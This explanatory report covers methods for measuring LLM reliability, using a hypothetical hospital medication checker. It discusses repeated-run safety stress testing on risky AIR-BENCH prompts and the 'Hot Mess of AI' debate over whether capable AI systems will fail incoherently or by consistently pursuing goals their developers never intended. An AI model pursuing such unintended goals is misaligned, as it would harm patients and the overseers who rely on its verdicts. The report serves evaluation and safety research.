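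The correction works for averages, but a judge's mistakes on one order may not be independent. A judge that confuses two drug names could misgrade all 20 repeats, which would look like a persistent failure. A judge's error rates can also change with the material it grades. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an assessor cannot generally apply error rates measured on one AI system to another. The human graders should therefore grade the tested model's answers to the same kinds of order. The assessor can also have the judge grade one stored answer several times, since any change in the grade must then come from the judge.

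### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers who test electronics often raise the temperature or voltage to expose weak parts sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by repeating safety prompts many times, with sampling temperature as one of the stresses. The 90 prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of risky requests, with five from each of 18 categories. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

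In the short test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the long test at temperature 0, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS when incoherent answers counted, 11 times when they did not, and about 4 times when only harmful answers counted.

Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can substantially understate risk, but more repeats make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The benchmark scores a safe answer 1, a failure to refuse clearly 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent answer 0. On this scale, the 9,000 answers from each model in the long test average about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The short test used the same prompts and temperature, so its much higher scores probably reflect a difference other than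 the number of repeats, perhaps in the grading.

A stronger argument for repetition is that every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the long test than in the short one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 changed three models' failure rates little and lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a test at high temperature will show at least as high a failure rate as one at the temperature the hospital uses.

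### Choosing which inputs to repeat

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five runs, 790 failed at least once in the longer test.

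Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a program to predict which of the clean prompts were most likely to fail. It used each prompt's wording and meaning, and learned from the results of the five-run test. The 10% of clean prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed did almost as well for Qwen. Most hidden failures were outside the riskiest 10%, so a low ranking does not show that a prompt is safe.

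Some of these hidden failures may also be grading errors. A human grader agreed with the automated judge on only 80% of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly fails 0.5% of good answers, independently on each run, then over 150 runs it will fail 53% of the prompts that always get good answers at least once.

The study also found an unsafe-answer rate of 0.63% for Gemma, whereas Broadwater had measured 19.5% for a model of the same name. The two studies used different prompt selections and temperatures. The gap is hard to explain because Broadwater and Broadwater did not retain the provider's exact model revision, number format or hardware.

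At the hospital, the assessor could search the 736 clean orders for those most like the failures, such as orders for the same drug or for patients with the same kidney problem. Running the closest 74 another 300 times each would take about 22,000 runs, slightly more than the original test. The assessor should keep these runs out of the overall failure rate, because orders chosen for their resemblance to failures are likely to be riskier than average.

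## Dividing the error between repetition and input

Repeated runs also let the assessor separate two sources of variation in results across the whole test. Results vary partly by chance, because the same order can pass on one run and fail on the next, and partly because some orders have a higher p(x) than others. The assessor can use the law of total variance to calculate how much each source contributes.

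### The two parts of the variance

Suppose the assessor draws one order from the operational profile and runs it once. Let Y be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and write p for p(x). For a given order, Y has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Over all orders,

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where E is the average over the profile. The first term is the chance variation among repeats of one order, averaged over the orders. The second is the variation in p from one order to another.

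Let μ be the average failure rate. The first term equals μ − E[p²] and the second equals E[p²] − μ², so they sum to μ(1 − μ), the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise.

For the medication checker, μ is 0.052 and E[p²] is 0.90 × 0.01² + 0.08 × 0.30² + 0.02 × 0.95² = 0.0253. The three groups of orders contribute as follows:

| p(x) | Share of orders | Chance within an order | Differences between orders |
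|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.0089 | 0.0016 |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0.0168 | 0.0049 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 0.0010 | 0.0161 |
| Total | 100% | 0.0267 | 0.0226 |

Chance within an order therefore accounts for 54% of the variance, and differences between orders for 46%.

Only the last group fails persistently, and it causes 37% of the failures. The 46% is not the persistent share of failures, because the middle group also adds to the differences between orders. That group fails intermittently, but its p(x) is well above the average.

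The total variance, μ(1 − μ), depends only on the average failure rate μ, so a test that runs each order once cannot show how much of the variance comes from chance and how much from differences between orders. The two checkers compared earlier both fail 1% of the time. The one that always repeats its failures has no chance variation, while chance accounts for 91% of the variance in the one that repeats them a tenth of the time.

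The split also depends on the temperature setting. If the verdict is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share due to chance from 54% to about 34%, and at temperature 0 that share disappears, apart from rounding effects. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied the same formula to comparisons between models. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, most of the noise at temperature 0.8 came from variation between repeated answers to the same question. At temperature 0.2, the total noise was similar, but most of it came from differences between questions.

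Repeating runs reduces only the noise from variation between runs of the same order. With one run on each of 1,000 orders, the standard error of the checker's estimated failure rate is 0.70 percentage points. Twenty runs per order reduce it to 0.49, and no number of repeats can bring it below 0.48. Running 2,000 different orders once each would give 0.50 with a tenth as many runs. An assessor who wants only the average failure rate should therefore test more orders instead of repeating runs. Repeats are useful for finding out which failures recur.

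### Estimating the split from a few runs

The variance of the observed failure rates across orders overestimates Var(p), because the observed rates also vary by chance. With K runs per order, the excess is E[p(1 − p)]/K. In the medication example, differences between orders would seem to account for 49% of the variance with 20 runs per order, 64% with three, and all of it with one.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) divides the variation in numerical answers among the user's intent, the wording and the model, and warns of the same bias. Its rule of thumb is that the simple calculation is reasonably stable only if most combinations of task and wording have at least 20 to 30 responses and very few have fewer than about five. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects scores, used only one run for each item and wording, so its estimate of the effect of wording also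 includes chance variation.

Counting pairs of runs removes the bias. An order that fails in 6 of 20 runs has 190 pairs of runs, and both runs fail in 15 of them, or 7.9%. In general, if an order fails in f of K runs, both runs fail in a fraction f(f − 1)/(K(K − 1)) of its pairs. The expected value of this fraction is exactly p², so its average over the orders estimates E[p²]. The assessor can calculate both parts of the variance from that average and the average failure rate.

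Pairs give the right answer only if the runs are independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that correlated runs inflate the estimated chance that two runs agree, and that pairing runs from different batches avoids the problem. Suppose the kidney patient's order fails in 40% of runs when the server is busy and 20% when it is quiet, and each state is equally likely in any hour. Two runs in the same hour both fail 10% of the time, whereas two runs in independently chosen hours both fail 9% of the time, the correct figure if p(x) is 0.30. An assessor who spreads the repeats over the day should also pair runs from different hours.

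### How often a failure repeats

E[p²] is also the probability that two runs of the same randomly chosen order both fail. For the medication checker it is 2.5%. If failures were independent from run to run, it would be 0.052², or 0.27%, about a ninth as much. The difference is Var(p).

If the assessor runs 1,000 orders twice each, about 25 fail both times, 27 fail only the first time, 27 fail only the second time, and 921 never fail. The second run fails for 49% of the 52 orders that failed the first time and for 2.8% of the 948 that passed, so a failure is about 17 times as likely after a failure as after a pass. Subtracting 2.8% from 49% gives 46%, which is also the share of the variance that comes from differences between orders. The two are the same because both equal the correlation between two runs of the same order.

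Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, calculated a similar ratio for mortgage applications. Their benchmark has 47 questions of the kind loan officers ask, such as which deposits count as large. Each comes with invented bank statements and application data. For each question and type of answer, there are two sets of documents. The researchers compared how often a model got the second set wrong after getting the first wrong and after getting it right, pooling three trials:

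| Model | Error rate | Second wrong after first wrong | Second wrong after first right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5% | 84.8% | 17.6% | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5% | 73.5% | 17.3% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

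A ratio of 1 would mean the errors were independent. Toles and colleagues conclude from Gemini's ratio of 10.7 that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the model, not from chance.

The ratio alone does not support that conclusion. A model could answer 90% of questions perfectly and guess on the rest, with an even chance of being right each time. It would have no persistent failures, but it would fail again half the time after a wrong answer and only 2.6% of the time after a right one, giving a ratio of 19. The third column is better evidence. Gemini got the second set wrong 76% of the time after getting the first wrong, which is more than guessing on a few hard questions would easily explain. By that measure, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small recur even more often than Gemini's. Their ratios are lower because they also fail more often after a success.

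The two sets of documents are also different inputs, so the ratio measures whether trouble with a question carries over to new documents. That is useful, but it does not measure resampling. The two answers can also be wrong for different reasons, since a model can omit a transaction from one list and wrongly include one in the other.

### Bias and variance in *The Hot Mess of AI*

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in a related way to predict how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently cause the same unwanted outcome, as it would if it pursued a goal its developers never intended. Or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures differ from run to run and serve no goal.

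Their formula is

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes some errors but gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. It approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance.

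The measure is simple to calculate for pass/fail results under squared error. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the correct value is always 0. An order with failure probability p then has error p, squared bias p² and variance p(1 − p). For the medication checker, the average error of 0.0520 consists of 0.0253 squared bias and 0.0267 variance, so variance makes up about 51% of the error. That share is also the chance that a second run on the same order succeeds after the first has failed.

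The earlier split put the share due to chance at 54%. Both calculations divide 0.0267 by a total, but the totals differ. The first measures how far results are from the average failure rate, and the second how far they are from the correct answer. The second total is larger by μ², or 0.0027, which is a small gap because failures are rare here. If every order had a p(x) of 0.30, all of the variance would be due to chance under the first split, since the orders would not differ, but 30% of the error would be bias under the second. If the checker failed on every run of every order, there would be no variation to divide under the first split, and all of the error would be bias under the second.

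For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Squared error gave qualitatively similar results. They also tried a version that uses only the model's most common answer. Under that version, the kidney patient's order would have no bias, because the model gets it right in 70% of runs. They did not calculate a share from this version because its terms cannot simply be averaged over questions.

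### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all frontier reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, which contains difficult science questions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and unit tests check the result; and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed 10 different sets of worked examples before each question and ran each set three times. The variance therefore includes some effect of changing the input, which an assessor who resamples the same input would exclude.

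Their most consistent finding is that variance accounts for a larger share of error as models reason for longer or take more actions. The researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length and compared the groups. Because harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, they also split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were almost equally accurate, but variance made up a clearly larger share of error in the longer half. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets the model think for longer, had a much smaller effect and slightly reduced variance's share of error for most models.

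Variance does not necessarily account for a larger share of the error as tasks get harder. On a pass/fail test where every item has the same failure probability p, its share is 1 − p, which falls as the items get harder. For the share to rise, the model must make the additional errors on some runs and avoid them on others.

The results on model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

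They also report a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is evidence of how 11 people use these words, not of how models fail.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that, on easier factual questions, repeated errors made up a larger share of errors in larger models. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. When the temperature-0 answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This fits the Qwen3 results on easy questions.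 The definition is strict, because an order that fails in 95% of runs has only a 46% chance of failing 15 times in a row, so some nearly persistent failures would count as inconsistent.

An assessor therefore has to rerun the test on a larger version of the medication checker, because the mix of failures may or may not change.

### Criticisms and replies

RobertM objects in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that variance's share of the error does not measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. A checker that failed in 49% of runs on every order would have the same 51% share as the medication checker, but more than nine times as many failures.

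Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to state that they care mainly about what the errors look like, not how often they occur. That is a fair purpose for the measure, but a safety assessment also needs the failure rate, which determines how many patients receive a wrong verdict. How the error divides between repetition and input helps predict whether a second run would catch a wrong verdict.

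RobertM also argues that the study shifts from its technical definition of incoherence to the ordinary meaning of the word. Results can vary without being aimless, since the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, as a poker player does by bluffing on some hands. A consistent error doesn't imply a goal either. The dose checker with the mistyped threshold has no purpose of its own, yet its error is all bias. The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In a reply reproduced with *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The term is "incoherence" in the abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper.

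The researchers kept their larger argument. One of them replied that a model whose unwanted behavior varies is less dangerous than one with a consistent wrong aim, because its failures are less likely to add up across runs. The revised post still presents the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of unintended goals. The experiments support this only weakly, since they mostly measure mistakes on questions with known answers. A model can get a science question wrong because it lacks knowledge, whatever its goals.

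The effect of reasoning length also has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The link would then come from the questions rather than the models. Either way, an assessor can use long reasoning to help identify orders that need more repeats, but the correlation does not show that making the checker reason less would make its verdicts more consistent.

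Another critic argued that the measure combines several kinds of failure. In a long task, a model may lose track of a fact it read at the start, or it may never look up a fact it needed. Both can make results vary from run to run, but they need different repairs. The critic proposed repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. For the kidney patient's order, the assessor could restate the patient's kidney function just before the verdict and run the order again. If p(x) fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the model was probably failing to use information it already had.

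### Causes and untested inputs

Without an experiment of that kind, neither split identifies a cause. A p(x) of 0.30 could arise because the model ignores kidney function, because it confuses two drugs or because the system prompt contains an ambiguous instruction, and the calculation would be the same in each case. Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

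Toles and colleagues looked for causes by reading Gemini's reasoning for 36 wrong answers to questions about lists of transactions. In a third of them, Gemini misclassified a transaction. In another 28%, it matched amounts incorrectly, for instance by accepting rent payments that added up to more than the application stated. Another 22% came from missing knowledge of the field, as when Gemini wrongly assumed that every wire transfer is international. Unlike a ratio of 10.7, these findings suggest specific repairs.

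Both splits also depend on the answers the assessor treats as correct. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the bias and variance measure cannot detect a model whose outputs stay consistent and pass the usual checks but gradually match reality less and less. Suppose new evidence leads regulators to halve a drug's maximum dose, but the pharmacists' answers still follow the old limit. A checker that accepts the old dose every time would show no variance on those orders, and its bias would appear only after someone updated the answers.

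Finally, neither calculation accounts for failures on inputs outside the sample. If one order in 10,000 involves a new drug on which the checker fails 95% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 orders has about a 90% chance of containing no such order. If it contains none, running the same 1,000 orders another 20 or even 2,000 times would not reveal the failure.

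## Changing the wording and details of the input

Repeating an order tests only the exact text that the assessor submits, but doctors write the same order in many ways. One writes "stage 4 chronic kidney disease" and another "CKD 4". Suppose the checker accepts an overdose whenever the order contains the abbreviation and flags it whenever the doctor writes the diagnosis in full. If doctors abbreviate in 30% of these orders, the checker accepts 30% of them, and the hospital's records look the same as those of a model with a p(x) of 0.30. An assessor who runs one of the orders 20 times sees either 20 failures or none, depending on whether it contains the abbreviation.

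The failure happens whenever an order contains "CKD 4", but it seems random to a pharmacist who has not noticed the abbreviation. Running the order a second time would not catch the failure, but a simple program that expands the abbreviation before the model reads the order would prevent it.

### The crossed design

The assessor can separate the effect of wording from chance by writing each order in several ways and running each version several times. The table shows invented results for four orders, each with ten wordings and ten runs per wording. The last two columns give the chance that exactly one of two runs fails, first for runs of the same wording and then for runs of different wordings.

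| Order | Failures in 10 runs, for each wording | Varies with | Disagreement, same wording | Disagreement, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Neither | 0% | 0% |
| B | 3, 4, 2, 3, 3, 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 | Repeats only | 44% | 42% |
| C | 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | Wording only | 0% | 47% |
| D | 9, 1, 0, 8, 2, 0, 1, 7, 2, 0 | Both | 21% | 45% |

Orders B, C and D all fail in 30 of 100 runs, but they need different responses. Rewording order B makes no difference beyond chance, so its failures come from the substance of the order and the random draws. Order C has a trigger in its wording, and the assessor should look for it. Some phrase in order D makes failure more likely but not certain. Disagreement rises from 21% to 45% when D's wording changes, so about half of the variation in its results comes from wording.

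Order A is stable, which is good only because it never fails. An order that failed in all 100 runs would be just as stable, but the assessor would suspect missing knowledge rather than an awkward phrase. The kidney patient's order, which has a p(x) of 0.30, could resemble either B or D, because the assessor has tested only one wording of it so far.

Repeating the same few wordings does not make up for testing too few. The formula for clean runs also applies to wordings if the assessor draws them at random from the ways doctors really write. If ten wordings never produce a failure, as many as 26% of all wordings could still do so, however often the assessor repeats those ten. With a limited budget, it is better to run many wordings once each and then repeat the ones that fail.

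### Checking that the meaning is the same

A paraphrase that changes the meaning can make a correct answer look like a failure. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write paraphrases, then discarded any that shared too many words with the original, because near-copies are a weak test. They kept the rest only if a model judge classified both versions as asking for the same information and a second program found that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark.

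Even a small rate of paraphrasing errors matters when each question has many paraphrases. If 2% of paraphrases change the meaning, about 13% of questions with seven paraphrases will have at least one that does.

Similarity scores alone are a poor check of whether a reworded input keeps its meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used them to choose replacements for medical terms. One of its examples changes "5 mg" to "five mg", which is harmless, but another replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). An order for 50 mg also looks much like one for 5 mg.

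For the medication checker, a pharmacist could write down the drug, dose, unit, route, frequency and relevant patient facts in each paraphrase and check that they all match the original. The pharmacist should do this before seeing the model's verdicts, to avoid rejecting paraphrases because of their results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose what to protect, followed a similar rule. It dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected, without repairing it or considering the tested models' answers, and kept 262 of 285.

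The assessor needs to take the same care when rewording the surrounding instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. For example, asking the checker to explain its reasoning first would be a different test rather than a paraphrase.

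### How sensitive models are to paraphrase

Early studies found large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million instances, in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another 2024 study, Llama-2-70B-chat's scores differed by 45 points between the best and worst prompts.

More recent work shows that average scores can hide sensitivity to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics at temperature 0. Rewording typically changed accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades.

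Each wording ran only once, so chance could have caused some of those conflicts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by the same group a few months later, separated the two effects with a crossed design. Four models answered about 400 questions, each in seven wordings, five times per wording at temperature 0.7. Changing the wording produced more disagreement than repeating it in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation within a question.

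The October study also compared repeating one wording five times with trying five wordings once each. Using five wordings raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five correct answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. An assessor who repeats a single wording will therefore tend to overestimate how dependable the checker is for doctors who write differently.

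Changes to individual words, such as adding typos, can lower scores more than paraphrasing does. *Brittlebench* found that the worst paraphrasing method lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points across six benchmarks, while the worst change to individual words lowered it by 6.5. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 5.7 and 9.3 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying up the language. The hospital's test set should therefore include the misspelled drug names and irregular spacing found in real orders.

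Estimates of how much wording matters vary widely. *Brittlebench* attributes up to half of the variance in a model's results to the changes it makes to the input, though that figure includes some chance variation. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, prompt wording accounts for only 2.7%. The two figures measure different things. Messing calculated the uncertainty in an average score, where a wording that hurts one question can help another, and reworded only the instructions, not the questions. A hospital needs to know how much the verdict on each individual order varies, because a correct verdict on one patient's order does not make up for a wrong verdict on another's.

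The effect of changing the input also depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, it attributes 4% to the prompt and 34% to repeated sampling. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable effect of paraphrasing on the average choices of four models, although individual choices could still have changed.

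### The objection about rigid scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks look for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the answer letters, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. The researchers tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

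This is strong evidence that rigid scoring inflated some of the older results, but it does not show that the answers were stable. When people graded answers to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions received the same grade under all 12 templates. On GPQA, the hardest science benchmark, 52% did. The averages stayed steady while the grades on individual questions changed, as in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

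Model judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, including length and the description of the judge's role. None of the features consistently improved agreement between judges. An assessor should keep the judge's prompt fixed throughout a crossed test, so that changes in the judge's instructions are not mistaken for effects of the order's wording.

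For the medication checker, the assessor should read the verdicts with the hospital's own software. If that software recognizes only the single word "flag" and treats "I would flag this order" as an acceptance, the rigid scoring is part of the system, and an overdose that the model flagged still reaches the patient.

### Finding the trigger

Once the assessor has one version of an order that fails and another that passes, changing one detail at a time can show which difference matters. Suppose the failing version contains "CKD 4", "0.5 mg" and "b.d.", a common abbreviation for twice a day. The passing version has "stage 4 chronic kidney disease", "500 micrograms" and "twice daily". The assessor starts with the failing version and makes one substitution at a time, with 20 runs for each:

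| Change to the failing version | Failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Diagnosis in full | 0 |
| Dose in micrograms | 20 |
| "Twice daily" | 20 |

Only changing the diagnosis removes the failure. To check this, the assessor puts "CKD 4" into the passing version, which should then fail.

Testing each detail in both the failing and passing versions matters because details can act together. If the failure needs both "CKD 4" and "b.d.", changing either one in the failing version stops it, but adding only one to the passing version doesn't cause it. If either abbreviation is enough by itself, changing only one doesn't stop the failure, but adding either one to the passing version causes it. When failures are intermittent, each version needs enough runs to show a real change in the failure rate.

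Engineers have used a similar method on conventional software. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) studied known faults in two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor. Starting from an input that made the program fail, Bishop varied two input values at a time, held the others constant and plotted where the program still failed. If it failed everywhere on the plot, neither of those two values was responsible. The plots with the smallest failing areas tended to contain the values that triggered the fault.

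After finding a trigger, the assessor should try it in other medication orders. If "CKD 4" causes failures with 40 different drugs, the problem with the abbreviation is general. If it causes failures with only one drug, expanding the abbreviation may still help, but the cause is probably narrower. The assessor can also change details that affect the correct verdict, such as the patient's age or the dose, as long as a pharmacist or a reliable rule supplies the new verdict.

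### Failures in 100,000 versions of a maths problem

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University changed details on a much larger scale to look for the rare failures of models that get almost every answer right. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures per million, compared with 1,000 per million for three nines.

Researchers turned nine school maths problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each. In one template, a woman makes a drink from teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, and the model has to work out how much sugar she used. The versions differ in the woman's name, the drink, the ratio and the total amount. A formula gives the correct answer to each version, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand.

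The researchers tested three small models. They counted a version as a failure if the most common of several answers was wrong or there was a tie. In three highlighted cases, one value of one detail accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Value | Share of failures | Share if failures were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 for the water in the ratio | 86% | 7% |
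| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7 for the share of balls that are blue | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 for the area of a field | 81% | 11% |

The written answers suggest why. Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons when the ratio contained a single cup, which the problem did not call for. In one version, gpt-oss calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

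Failures became more concentrated as each majority vote included more answers. Kim and colleagues measured concentration on a scale where 0 means that failures are spread evenly over the values of a detail, and numbers near 1 mean that almost all of them share one value. For Qwen on a problem about fog moving across a city, the score for the most concentrated detail rose from 0.63 with four answers per vote to 0.91 with sixteen. Majority voting removes many errors that appear in only a minority of runs, so a larger share of the remaining failures comes from inputs that the model usually gets wrong.

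The study therefore shows that failures that survive a vote are often systematic, but not that all of a model's failures are. The concentration also varies between problems. For Gemini on a problem about popcorn, the highest figure was only about 0.2.

### Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

Measuring rare failures by random testing takes many runs. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate, an assessor needs about 10 million runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by testing risky inputs more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

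Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the population of interest, and Q(x) its probability in the test. If f(x) is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

The ratio P/Q gives less weight to failures on inputs that the test includes too often. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q assigns a nonzero probability to every input on which the model can fail.

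Suppose an improved checker fails on 20% of orders that contain "CKD 4" and on no others, and that 1% of all orders contain the abbreviation. The true failure rate is then 0.2%. A random sample of 1,000 orders would contain about two failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If the assessor instead draws half of the 1,000 orders from those with "CKD 4", about 100 of them will fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is still 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%, but its standard error is only 0.019 points. Random sampling would need about 55,000 orders to get the same standard error.

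Usually the assessor doesn't know in advance which inputs are risky. Kim and colleagues found them with the cross-entropy method, which learns Q from the failures:

1. Draw a batch of versions, at first giving every value of each detail the same chance, and record which ones fail.
2. For each detail, calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, using the weights P/Q.
3. Shift the sampling probabilities one-tenth of the way towards those shares, and draw the next batch.
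4. After ten rounds, mix the learned distribution with the original one, which supplies 10% to 50% of the draws, and estimate the failure rate.

The mixing in the last step limits how much weight a single failure can have. If the original distribution supplies 10% of the draws, no failure can have a weight above 10. Without the mixing, one failure on an input that is very unlikely under Q could dominate the result. The problem already appears in the example of the improved checker, where an unexpected failure on an order without "CKD 4" would have a weight of 1.98 and almost double the estimate.

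The largest reduction was for Gemini on the problem about the field, where importance sampling needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. Most of the reductions were much smaller, between 1 and 17 times, and there was almost none for Gemini on the popcorn problem. The researchers also chose the best result from many combinations of sample sizes, whereas an assessor would have to choose the sizes in advance.

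The estimates show differences between models that look equally good. On one problem, with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of versions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three scored above 99.9%, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss.

The lowest failure rate the study estimated was 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines limit in its title. The method needs at least one failure in a batch to learn from, so the researchers could not use it at higher vote counts for ten of the 27 combinations of model and problem, where they found no failures. Kim and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well without voting or when failures are spread out, and they leave larger models to future work.

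The drug, dose, frequency and kidney function in the medication checker's input suit this method, but a doctor's free-text note has no fixed set of values. Every version of a maths problem had equal weight, whereas the hospital would have to set P to its operational profile. It would also need a reliable source of correct verdicts for tens of thousands of artificial orders.

### Concentrated failures that still vary

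These results are compatible with the finding of Hägele and colleagues that errors vary more from run to run as models reason for longer, because failures can be concentrated on a few inputs without recurring on every run of those inputs. Suppose all of a model's failures came from 1% of inputs, and the model failed on each of those inputs in half of its runs. The failures would be highly concentrated, yet half of the error would come from variance.

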